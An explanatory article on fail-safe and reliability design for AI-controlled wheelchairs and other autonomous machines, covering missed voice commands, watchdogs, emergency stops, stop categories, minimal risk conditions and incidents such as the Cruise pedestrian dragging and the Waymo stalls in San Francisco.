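# Reliability and fail-safe design for AI systems that control physical movement, such as assistive wheelchairs

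## Why is an error worse when AI controls movement?

A powered wheelchair is a seat on a battery-driven base that most riders steer with a joystick. A smart wheelchair also has sensors and a computer that does part of the driving. According to Simpson's *Smart wheelchairs* (2005), researchers have built them since the early 1980s, mainly for people who cannot manage an ordinary powered chair because of tremor, spasticity, poor sight or cognitive impairment. In many newer designs the computer runs artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. Engineers who work on reliability and fail-safe design try to establish how often such a machine will go wrong and what happens to the rider when it does.

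Benayed and Masmoudi (2026), in *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM*, built a wheelchair that the rider drives with five spoken words: forward, backward, left, right and stop. Suppose that on a similar chair "forward" stays in force until the next command. If the rider says "stop" and the speech recogniser misses the word, the chair keeps rolling. Engineers call this a missed command. Such errors are not rare, as Benayed and Masmoudi measured a word error rate of 6.7 percent in quiet surroundings and 11.5 percent in noise of 65 decibels. Their chair responds about 0.8 seconds after the end of a spoken command, so a rider needs most of a second to notice that the word has had no effect, perhaps another second to repeat it, and 0.8 seconds more for the second attempt to work. At one metre per second, a slow walking pace, the chair travels about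 two and a half metres before it begins to brake.

In a dictation program, the same recognition error puts a wrong word on the screen, which the user notices and corrects. In the wheelchair, two and a half metres of travel may take the user over the edge of a kerb, and a fall can't be undone. The time available for correction also depends on how close the chair is to hazards such as stairs.

The person at risk is often the one least able to intervene. PG Drives Technology's *R-net Technical Manual* (2015), for a widely used wheelchair control system, advises releasing the joystick if the chair moves unexpectedly, but a rider who steers by voice has no joystick to release. Many of the intended users of smart wheelchairs also could not jump clear or reach a button. Simpson cites a survey in which 85 percent of the clinicians who responded saw patients every year who could not use a powered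 wheelchair because they lacked the motor skills, strength or eyesight. In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) describe the same difficulty with a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm, which moves towards the body of a user who often cannot physically intervene.

Unwanted movement was already a problem in powered wheelchairs before AI was used to control them. *Development and Evaluation of an Advanced Real-Time Electrical Powered Wheelchair Controller* (Wang, 2012) gives figures from one year of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, in which uncontrolled movement made up 47 percent of incidents, collisions 17 percent, and falls and tips 15 percent. These figures are old and come from filed reports, so they do not show how often a given rider will have an accident. Wang adds that accidents are more likely for riders with little strength or slow reactions in their arms.

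### From the rider's hand to the wheels

An ordinary powered wheelchair has a short control chain. The input device, usually a joystick, turns the rider's movement into an electrical signal. A power module turns that signal into current for two motors, one for each driven wheel. Brakes hold the chair when the stick returns to the centre. Riders who cannot use a hand joystick may use a chin or head joystick, or a tube they sip and puff into.

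The chair has no steering wheel. It turns because one driven wheel runs faster than the other, and *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* sets out the relation. If v_R and v_L are the speeds of the right and left wheels and W is the distance between them, then:

forward speed = (v_R + v_L) / 2

turning rate = (v_R − v_L) / W

An error of 0.2 metres per second in one wheel's speed can take a wheelchair off a narrow pavement in two seconds. If the wheels are half a metre apart and the right one runs at 1.0 metres per second while the left one runs at 0.8, the chair moves forward at 0.9 metres per second and turns left at 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, per second. After two seconds it has turned 46 degrees and moved about 70 centimetres sideways.

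A smart wheelchair usually places its computer between the input device and the power module. Simpson explains that early add-on systems intercepted the joystick's voltages, modified them and passed them on. *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces* describes replacing the joystick's two voltages, each between 0 and 5 volts, with the outputs of two converter chips. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, use a similar method for a chair that a remote caregiver can drive. A microcontroller generates the signals a joystick would produce and feeds them in at the joystick's connector. They have so far tried the design only on a small-scale vehicle. Newer commercial chairs, including R-net models, send digital messages instead of voltages, so the computer would have to imitate those messages.

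When a program controls a wheelchair by supplying the joystick's voltages, the manufacturer's controller and its built-in protections stay unchanged. But the power module receives the same voltages whether a hand or a program produced them. The spring that centres a released joystick also no longer guarantees a stop, because a program can hold the signal at "forward" for as long as it runs.

An AI component in this chain can interpret the user, perceive obstacles, or choose the motion. Benayed and Masmoudi's neural network turns sound into driving words, and in VoiceGuard a large language model turns a spoken request for a drink into a structured instruction for the arm. *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs* (Leaman and La, 2017) reports the use of neural networks to perceive obstacles. A second trained model in VoiceGuard chooses the motion, producing arm movements from camera images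 and a fixed instruction.

The AI's job affects how easily its errors can cause harm. On the NavChair, a smart wheelchair from the University of Michigan, the obstacle avoidance software protected riders when the recogniser missed or confused voice commands, according to Simpson. An error in interpretation could therefore hurt someone only if the obstacle avoidance software also failed to prevent it. When an AI component chooses the motion, its output goes straight to the power module and the motors unless the designer adds a safeguard in between.

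### Hazard, fault, failure and safe state

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, faults and failures, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a situation that can lead to physical harm, such as a wheelchair rolling towards a staircase, even if nothing in the chair has broken. A fault is a defect in a part or a program, such as a cracked wire or a wrong sign in a line of code. A failure occurs when the system stops doing what it should. A fault can go unnoticed for years before it causes a failure, and many failures don't create a hazard.

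In tests by Chandra and colleagues, vibration knocked out the inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's tilt, while the cameras and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, kept recording. If a loose connection was responsible, that was the fault, and the loss of data was the failure. A hazard would also have required, for example, a rider on a steep ramp who relied on the tilt reading for a warning.

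A safe state is a condition in which the risk is acceptable. Chandra and colleagues define theirs by timing, with the motors going to neutral half a second after the last valid command and the brake engaging one second later. For a wheelchair, the safe state is usually standing still, though PG Drives Technology warns that a flat battery can strand a rider in the middle of a road. Engineers therefore distinguish fail-safe machines, which give up their function to reach a safe state, from fail-operational ones, which keep their full function after a failure.

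### Reliability and safety

Reliability means doing the job, and safety means not causing harm. A wheelchair that never starts is safe as far as its movement goes, but it is useless. A perfectly reliable chair carries out every command, even one that would drive it off a kerb.

The kerb is a realistic example, because obstacle sensors often miss it. Simpson notes that ultrasonic and infrared sensors are poorly suited to detecting drop-offs. Over a dark, smooth floor they have to point almost straight down to receive an echo, so they detect a drop-off only when the chair is too close to stop. Benayed and Masmoudi seem to claim too much when they write that their chair's automatic slowing and stopping means an incorrect voice instruction never compromises the user's safety. The chair's main sensor is a two-dimensional lidar, which scans a single plane. When that plane is level, the lidar can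 detect a wall or a pedestrian but not a descending staircase.

Test results often measure reliability without showing whether a system is safe. Benayed and Masmoudi report that their chair reached its goal in 94 percent of trials, but a chair that stops short in a corridor and a chair that runs into somebody would both count among the other 6 percent. VoiceGuard's arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps. A missed grasp makes the arm less reliable, but it is more likely to leave the user without a drink than to injure anyone.

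The two aims can also conflict. Chandra and colleagues require the chair to halt when an obstacle comes within 50 centimetres along its path, and this stop overrides the rider's joystick. Applied literally, the rule would keep a rider from pulling up to a table. Simpson describes smart wheelchairs with a separate doorway mode that lets the chair get closer to objects, but at a lower speed.

### Wrong outputs from working parts

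Some failures are random hardware failures, such as a broken wire, a dead battery or an overheated motor. Engineers can't predict exactly when a part will fail, but they can estimate how often that type of part fails and build in checks to detect failures. The R-net controller runs safety checks up to 100 times a second. When it finds a serious electrical problem, it prevents the chair from driving and displays a code that identifies the module involved.

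Design faults are present from the first day in every copy of the machine, so replacing a part with an identical one doesn't fix them. Chandra and colleagues point out one in their own prototype. The emergency stop button sends its signal through the microcontroller that drives the motors, and no separate switch cuts the power. If the microcontroller's output froze in the "on" position, the motors could stay powered even after someone presses the button. Engineers can correct a fault like this once they find it, in this case by adding the missing switch.

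A learned component can also produce a wrong output when no part has broken and the program is running as written. VoiceGuard handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly, and its delivery success varied with the lighting and the background. These results show that such errors occur in a working machine, but they are weak evidence of how the system would perform for people who use wheelchairs, because the tests were small and one of the researchers spoke all 60 commands.

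An engineer can add a missing switch or correct a line of code, but can't fix a neural network's error this way, because the network's behaviour comes from a very large number of trained values and no single value is the mistake. One could still call the error a design fault, since it was there when the machine left the workshop. More training may lower the error rate. Benayed and Masmoudi cut theirs from 12.3 to 6.7 percent by training an existing recogniser further on recordings of their own commands. The errors that remain are part of the component's normal operation.

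These errors raise no fault signal because fault detectors often check only whether a signal has stopped or come late. Chandra and colleagues list ten cases, most of them detected this way. They treat a camera as failed when its pictures are stale, and the main computer as failed when it misses five of the pulses it should send to the microcontroller ten times a second. In *Place Cell-Like Activity in the Primary Sensorimotor and Premotor Cortex*, a study that used a modified commercial wheelchair, the motor controller likewise stopped the chair after one second without commands.

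Suppose a learned component wrongly commands "forward, one metre per second" at the top of a staircase. In Chandra and colleagues' design, every command carries a sequence number, a time stamp and a checksum, which shows whether the message was damaged on the way. The wrong command would pass all three checks, and because it arrives on time, it would reset the timer that would otherwise stop the chair. None of the ten cases covers a well-formed command that is wrong, partly because a person gives the driving commands in their system. Their separate obstacle stop would catch some bad commands, but probably not one that leads down a staircase.

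Speech recognisers of the type Benayed and Masmoudi use calculate a probability for each possible output, and a designer can have the chair ignore outputs with low probabilities. This helps somewhat, but the probability describes how well the sound matches the words in the training data. Xiao and Cossovich point out that the microphone picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the user's. If a caregiver nearby says "forward" to somebody else, the match may be excellent, and the system then recognises a false command, one the rider never gave.

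The machine can detect this kind of error only by comparing the command with information from outside the component that produced it, such as readings from a distance sensor aimed at the floor ahead. Without that check, only the rider can notice the error, by feeling that the chair has not stopped. If the chair is controlled only by voice, the rider's second "stop" goes through the same microphone and recogniser as the first, so it may fail for the same reason.

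## When is stopping safe, and when must the machine keep working?

When a wheelchair's electronics detect a fault, they usually stop the chair. Stopping is simple to implement and often the right response, but the rider can still be in danger in a stopped chair, and hard braking can injure them. So for each fault, the designer has to decide whether the chair should keep working and, if so, for how long.

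### Names for the responses to a fault

Engineers use terms such as fail-safe and fail-operational for these choices, but not consistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the automotive literature and found that many publications never define the terms. Some writers call a car fail-operational only if it keeps its full function after a fault. Others use the term for a car that keeps just enough function to reach a safe stop, which can require much less duplicated equipment.

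Stolte and colleagues base their own definitions on four criteria: whether the system has a fault, whether it can still be in a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether it does so as well as a system without faults would. Their safe state is any "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". They then combine the safe state and the function in one number, o(f), where f stands for the fault or faults present:

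o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function

o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state but no longer provides its function

o(f) = −1 in all other cases

A system with o(f) = −1 is fail-unsafe, and one with o(f) = 0 is fail-safe. A system with o(f) = 1 is fail-operational if it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should, and fail-degraded if it performs less well but still safely. The table shows how one fault, a crash of the main computer in a self-driving wheelchair, can lead to each of these four outcomes.

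| Response | What the chair does after the crash | o(f) | What the designer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-unsafe | Rolls on at the last commanded speed | −1 | Nothing |
| Fail-safe | Brakes and stays where it is | 0 | A timer and a brake that work without the computer |
| Fail-degraded | Continues the trip slowly | 1, with reduced performance | A simpler second computer with its own obstacle sensor |
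| Fail-operational | Continues the trip at full speed | 1, with full performance | A second full computer, with sensors and power supply |

Many engineers also call a component fail-silent if it gives no output once it has failed. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out, partly because the literature does not separate it clearly from fail-safe. They also point out that silence is informative when a component is supposed to be active all the time. Wheelchair designers rely on this when they fit a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine when an expected signal fails to arrive. Without a watchdog, a fail-silent computer can still leave the chair fail-unsafe, because the motors may keep running on the last command they received.

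A label such as "fail-safe" always applies to a particular fault or combination of faults. A chair may be fail-safe when its computer crashes but fail-unsafe if a brake has also worn out. According to Stolte and colleagues, a single combination that the designer has not covered invalidates a label given to the whole system.

The label also depends on which part of the machine it describes. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car in which two electric motors, A and B, jointly turn the steering. When motor A develops a fault, it stops producing force, so it is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the force the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded.

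The two drive motors of a wheelchair cannot replace each other in this way. If the wheels are half a metre apart and the right one stops while the left keeps running at 0.8 metres per second, the chair turns right at about 90 degrees per second. A fail-safe chair must therefore stop both motors when either one has a fault.

### One fault in four places

Suppose a self-driving wheelchair is moving at one metre per second with a rider who cannot use a joystick. The main computer, which reads the sensors and plans the route, crashes. Half a second later, a small separate microcontroller detects that the commands have stopped.

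In a level corridor, the microcontroller should brake. The chair has already rolled half a metre, and with gentle braking it needs about another half metre to stop. A fail-safe design is enough here, and it requires a watchdog and a brake but no second computer. Stopping leaves the rider stuck, so the chair also needs a call button or phone link that does not run through the crashed computer.

The chair should also stop on a ramp, but cutting the motor current may not stop it. Chandra and colleagues' design leaves one second between neutral and braking. If the wheels turn freely during that second, a chair going down a slope of 1 in 12 would speed up to about 1.8 metres per second and travel 1.4 metres. Sudden full braking can also be dangerous, because a rider with weak trunk muscles may slide or tip forwards, especially on a slope. A fail-safe design for ramps therefore needs brakes that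 hold without power and a motor controller that can still slow the chair smoothly after the main computer fails. This adds little hardware if the motor controller is already a separate unit.

Stopping in the middle of a road crossing is dangerous. If the chair's main computer fails halfway across a seven-metre road, the chair still has three and a half metres to travel, which takes seven seconds at half speed. To reach the far kerb, it needs a second computer, an obstacle sensor that this computer can read by itself, a power feed that still works after the fault that disabled the main computer, and a switch that determines which computer controls the motors. If the rider could use a joystick, handing over control to them would be a much cheaper backup.

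How useful this equipment is depends on how often the computer crashes. If it crashed once in every 1,000 hours of driving, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a crash during a seven-second crossing would be about two in a million. A rider who crosses ten roads a day would then have about a 0.7 percent chance each year of coming to a halt in traffic. The chair can also test its backup at the kerb and stay there if the test fails. The backup then has to work only for the next few seconds, which is far easier to achieve than having it work for the whole trip.

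The lift doorway is a less clear case. A chair that stops halfway through keeps the lift from leaving, if the door's safety sensor works, and the door may bump the rider's arms or feet, but neither is as urgent as approaching traffic. The chair could stop and then creep a metre forwards or back, using a record of its recent wheel movements and a contact bumper, without needing a second planning computer. Because someone may have stepped in behind the chair since it entered, it should move only if a working sensor shows that the way is clear. Otherwise, it should stay put and let a bystander push it, which requires a brake that people can release by hand.

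Choosing among these four responses is difficult once the main computer has crashed, because that computer is the part that can tell a corridor from a crossing. The chair therefore has to choose its response before the fault occurs. Stolte and colleagues describe Safe Halt, a system for cars from the German research project UNICAR*agil* that works this way. During normal driving, the car's main system keeps working out an emergency path to a suitable stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along it. If the main system fails, Safe Halt follows the latest stored path, and a separate obstacle detector monitors the strip of road ahead so that the car can slow down for anything in the way.

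By Stolte and colleagues' definition, a car that drives to the roadside under Safe Halt is fail-safe because it gives up its trip. The part that selects between the normal and emergency paths must be fail-operational, because the car needs it to reach the roadside. A wheelchair that creeps to the far kerb and stops would also be fail-safe, although some of its parts must keep working for another seven seconds.

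### A stop that threw a passenger from her seat

In February 2020, a small driverless EasyMile shuttle run by the city mobility programme in Columbus, Ohio, stopped so abruptly that one of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. Smart Columbus' *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024) gives the speed as 7.1 miles per hour, or about 3.2 metres per second. If the shuttle took one second to stop, it slowed at about a third of the acceleration of gravity, and the friction of a smooth seat may not hold a person against that.

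EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, which Smart Columbus compares to a steering wheel slipping in a driver's hands. The shuttle has a "safety chain", a set of conditions that must all hold while it moves. The deviation broke one of them, and the shuttle braked as its designers intended. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, then suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states.

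EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2020). The first claim is hard to accept in full, because EasyMile then loosened the safety chain's rules to make sudden stops rarer, within what Smart Columbus calls established safety limits. If the looser rules are safe, a gentler response to the steering deviation would probably have been safe too. The shuttles also received seat belts and an audio warning, and Smart Columbus (2020) acknowledged that the adjustments would not entirely prevent sudden stops.

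The shuttle reached a safe state, but the injury happened while it was braking. Designers therefore have to specify how fast a machine brakes as well as the state it ends in. A wheelchair moves more slowly than the shuttle did, but many of its riders are less able to brace themselves. On a road, hard braking also endangers the people behind. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told the regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking by its cars could increase the risk of rear-end collisions.

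### The minimal risk condition

When an automated road vehicle cannot or should not continue a trip, it is meant to reach what engineers call the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the widely used levels of driving automation, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the car must reach the minimal risk condition without a person's help, at least within the conditions its makers designed it for.

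SAE International does not prescribe where a car should stop, so the car may halt in its current path, leave the active lanes, or return to its depot. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, is similarly flexible. It has a motorway car with a minor sensor fault pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar might halt at once. In 2022, BSI also widened its definition from the risk of a crash to the risk of "a collision or other loss", which would cover a passenger who falls from a seat when there is no collision.

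Stolte and colleagues define a minimal risk condition as whatever condition a vehicle's safety mechanisms bring it to, and its risk may still be higher than society accepts. One draft international standard treats a minimal risk condition as equivalent to a safe state, while a technical report from the same standards organisation distinguishes the two. Stolte and colleagues side with the technical report.

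Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, thinks the term "minimal risk condition" covers two different ideas. In an essay for the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, he proposes separating them. The "attainable" minimal risk condition is the best stop the vehicle can achieve with its present limitations, including those of the driving system. The "expected" minimal risk condition is the stop that a fully working driving system could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road.

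Smith gives three examples. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, a stop in the lane is the attainable condition but not the expected one. The car can still roll and steer and the shoulder is free, so Smith expects it to stop on the shoulder and counts anything less as a failure of the driving system.

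Smith argues that without this distinction, the definition of level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is any stop that a car can achieve in its present state, then every car that stops has achieved it. A car that always stops in its lane when the human does not take over would qualify as level 4, though engineers have long treated such a car as the standard example of level 3. Smith therefore wants the definition to require at least a stop outside the active lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

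He concedes that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The distinction still helps with the wheelchair on the crossing, whose wheels, motors and battery all work. A functioning computer would take it to the kerb. If it halts between the lanes, it has reached its attainable condition but not the expected one, and the manufacturer should not be able to call that a successful fail-safe stop.

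### Pulling over with a person under the car

Such a floor specifies where a vehicle should end up, but the vehicle must also determine whether it can move there safely. A driverless Cruise taxi failed to do this in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.

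About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi started moving again to pull over. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi dragged the pedestrian for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, after the manoeuvre had begun. The trapped pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a degraded mode that brought the taxi to a halt. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

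Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) agrees on the main point, that the taxi should have stayed where it was. According to the report, the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on the type, location and apparent severity of a collision. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and stated that the taxi would have remained stationary with the corrected version.

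Koopman reports that the investigators found no broken part and no software malfunction. The taxi correctly carried out a fallback meant for a different situation. Such a case falls outside the definitions of Stolte and colleagues, who assume that engineers have specified the system adequately and accounted for all its technical limits. A watchdog also cannot catch this kind of error, in which working parts produce the wrong output.

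Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located all nearby pedestrians, including anyone who may be underneath it. He adds that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified, even if it blocked the road. He suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for stalling in traffic pushed the designers towards moving off quickly. Wheelchair designers should apply the same caution to the lift doorway, since a chair that has just met resistance may have somebody's foot under a wheel.

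### Standing still by the hundred

On 20 December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped where they should have kept moving. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote employee a request for confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stayed in the street until they received a reply.

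A made-up example shows how quickly this happens. If ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Waymo's actual figures are not public. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the company declined at a public hearing to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

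SFCTA reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, citing Waymo data that city officials presented. There may have been fewer stalled cars than stoppages, because one car can stall several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

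A single car poses little risk if it waits at a junction where the traffic lights have lost power, and a cautious human driver might briefly do the same. But hundreds of waiting cars obstruct a city. Stolte and colleagues make the general point that engineers can judge whether a state is safe only by considering neighbouring systems, such as other road users. For a car in a fleet, those systems include the fleet's other cars, which receive the same software and encounter the same power cut at the same time.

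In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith cites the stalled cars as evidence for his minimum standard. He says that if a car waiting for remote help simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the more appropriate classification. He also notes that the term "minimal risk condition" may soon change to "mitigated risk condition". The new term would imply a weaker guarantee, but it would not specify where a car should stop.

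Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. Half a year later, its cars stalled again. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. The mayor wrote to the state government that others stopped in travel lanes and trapped public shuttle buses. Waymo answered that it had served other large events successfully. Crowds and dense traffic seem to have caused these stalls, and information about power cuts would not help with those.

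### Machines that fall when the power goes

A four-wheeled chair or a car at least remains upright when it stops. A robot on two legs, or a vehicle on two side-by-side wheels, stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance. It behaves like a broomstick standing on an open palm. Once the corrections end, any small lean grows, and for small angles it grows according to this formula:

lean after t seconds = initial lean × cosh(t × √(g / h))

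Here g is the acceleration of gravity, h is the height of the centre of mass, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows almost exponentially. With the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, a lean of one degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.25 seconds. A legged robot may fall even faster, because its knees can fold when the motors lose power. A 65-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 70 centimetres releases about 450 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from 4.5 metres.

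An emergency stop that cuts the power at once can make a legged robot fall on the person who pressed the button. Designers can have the robot kneel or sit down under control before the power is cut, a sequence that emergency-stop standards allow in general. They can also fit joint brakes that lock without power, which keep the legs from folding but do not stop a rigid robot from toppling. Other options are to keep people at least a body length away, or to avoid the problem altogether by mounting the robot's upper body on a wide wheeled base.

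A wheelchair that is balancing on two wheels can't safely shut down when a part fails, because it would fall over. The iBOT, a powered chair developed by inventor Dean Kamen's company DEKA, can rise onto two wheels to bring the rider to the eye level of a standing person. Enough of its sensors, computers and motors must then keep working to maintain the balance until the other wheels are back on the ground. Its backup must also be able to balance the chair, which requires fast sensors and a capable controller of its own, whereas the backup in an ordinary chair can be as simple as a timer and a brake.

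### Does autonomy require fail-operational design?

An autonomous machine with no driver to take over needs a fallback of its own, but that fallback may be much more modest than full function. Stolte and colleagues write that at level 4 and above the designer cannot count on a driver as a fallback, and engineers often give this as the reason such a machine must be fail-operational. In SAE International's examples for level 4, however, a car switches to backup power or a second computing module to reach a minimal risk condition, possibly at limited speed, and is not required to finish its trip.

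Part of the disagreement is over what "fail-operational" means. If it describes any machine that can still reach a safe stop, most autonomous vehicles on public roads need to be fail-operational, but few need to be under the stricter definition of Stolte and colleagues.

It is more useful for a designer to ask how long the machine must keep working before it reaches a place where it can safely stop. In a level corridor, it needs only the time it takes to brake. A biped needs a second or two to kneel, and the wheelchair on the crossing needs about seven seconds. A car in the fast lane of a motorway may need a minute, and an airliner over an ocean may need hours. The claim that autonomy requires fail-operational design is true for the airliner and for any machine that people need to keep working until help arrives. In most situations, a wheelchair needs only a slow backup system that lasts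 for one road crossing, provided someone can then help the rider.

Duplicating parts also protects only against the failure of those parts. A second identical computer in the Cruise taxi would probably have classified the collision as a side impact too, and requests from a second computer in each Waymo car would have gone into the same queue for confirmation. Both companies responded by changing their software.

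## How do you build a stop that works when the AI does not?

A stop protects the rider from a failed component only if it works without that component. Engineers therefore have a wiring rule that the path from the stop request to the brake must not pass through that component. Chandra and colleagues' prototype breaks this rule because its stop button signals through the microcontroller that drives the motors. A spoken "stop" also breaks the rule if the fault is in the speech recogniser, though it may work well enough when a pedestrian steps in front of the chair.

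A stop path can be independent of one failure but not another. A switch that tells the motor controller to slow the wheels still works when the AI computer crashes, but not when the motor controller locks up. To check a design, an engineer can assume that each component in turn has frozen while giving its most dangerous output, and trace whether a stop request still reaches the brakes. The check should include parts that two paths share by accident, such as a fuse, an earth wire or a plug.

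### From the brake to the button

Powered wheelchairs commonly have an electromagnetic brake on each motor. Springs press a plate against a disc on the motor shaft, and current through a coil pulls the plate away. The chair can move only while that current flows, so a flat battery, a blown fuse or a cut cable applies the brake without any action by software. The brake does not stop a chair that is following a wrong command from a working computer, because the coil still carries current. It also fails if its lining has worn down, if the transistor that feeds the coil has shorted, or if a helper has left the manual release open after pushing the chair. ISO's *Wheelchairs* (2022), the international standard for wheelchair control systems, has a separate test of whether a chair can stop after it loses power.

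The same logic applies to stop switches. A switch can signal a stop by closing a circuit, as a doorbell button does, or by opening one that normally carries current. A broken wire stops the chair in the second design, but in the first it goes unnoticed until someone needs the switch. One wheelchair manual, *S-636/S-646*, says the controller reverses the polarity of its switch input in certain modes "to effect a fail safe system", presumably so that an unplugged switch counts as a stop.

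A stop button that works by opening a circuit has no effect if worn insulation lets the two wires touch, because the resulting short circuit bypasses the switch. The contacts can also weld together, so ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996) requires the button to push them apart through rigid parts rather than a spring, because a small weld could stop a spring from separating them.

Designers catch the short circuit by giving the button two contacts with separate wires and a monitor that compares them. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes such an arrangement for industrial machines. If one contact opens and the other stays closed, the monitor stops the machine and should prevent a restart until somebody has repaired the fault. Assembly Magazine calls the aim "control reliability", meaning that no single component failure may prevent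 a normal stop. Without the comparison, one contact could weld shut unnoticed, and the machine might run for months with only the other working.

Two channels still fail together if water gets into a plug they share, or if one faulty program reads both. A second contact on Chandra and colleagues' button would help little if both wires ended at the same microcontroller. The monitor can detect a welded contact only when somebody presses the button, so the button needs regular tests.

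A watchdog is a timer in a separate circuit that can trigger a stop without a person. It detects crashes, frozen programs and broken cables, but not a wrong command that arrives on time. It can also fail if a small background routine sends the pulses that reset the timer, because they may continue after the program that plans the motion has hung. A relay computer between the AI and the motors can cause the same problem by repeating the last command it received. The planning program should therefore send the pulse itself, once per completed cycle, and the timer should measure the age of the original command.

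The length of the timeout is a compromise. With a timeout of one second, a chair moving at 1.5 metres per second rolls 1.5 metres before it begins to brake. A timeout of a tenth of a second reduces this to 15 centimetres, but then a brief gap in a radio link also stops the chair, and every needless stop jolts the rider.

A dead-man switch monitors the rider instead of the computer. An ordinary joystick is a dead-man switch. The wheelchair manufacturer Invacare explains in a user manual that a released stick returns to neutral and the chair slows down and stops. This protects a rider who faints or whose hand slips off, but not one whose hand clamps around the stick in a spasm. Hand controls for industrial robots often have a three-position switch, which stops the robot both when the user lets go and when the user squeezes hard. On a wheelchair, the same switch might stop the chair every few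 minutes if the rider has frequent spasms. If a computer supplies the joystick's voltages, letting go of the stick no longer stops the chair unless the designer builds a new dead-man function.

The emergency stop button lets a person respond to dangers the automatic parts miss, such as a working chair heading for a staircase. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop override every other function, and that nobody have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. But ISO also forbids using the button as a substitute for other safeguards. Somebody has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button, which may take longer than the chair takes to reach the stairs.

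Many wheelchairs have no red emergency stop button, so riders use the on/off button instead. Invacare describes pressing it while driving as an emergency stop. VELA's *R-NET Quick Guide* (2010) tells users to do this only in an emergency, because it may shorten the life of the drive components. This advice may help protect the machine, but it gives riders a reason never to practise the stop. The button is also usually on the joystick panel, where a rider who steers by voice may be unable to reach it.

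### Cutting the power or slowing down first

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories, which the robot-arm maker Universal Robots defines in *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

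Switching off a wheelchair's electronics while it is moving resembles a category 0 stop. Releasing the joystick resembles category 1 if the motors slow the chair and then lose power as the brakes engage. A chair that uses its motors to hold still on a ramp is in a category 2 stop, and it rolls if the controller fails. The 1996 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard allows only categories 0 and 1, both of which end by cutting power to the motors.

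Category 0 does not specify how quickly the machine must come to rest. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a drive without power coasts to a stop if no outside force keeps it moving. A chair without spring brakes would therefore keep rolling, and it might speed up on a slope. A chair with spring brakes can stop too abruptly, because the springs clamp with the same force regardless of who is in the seat.

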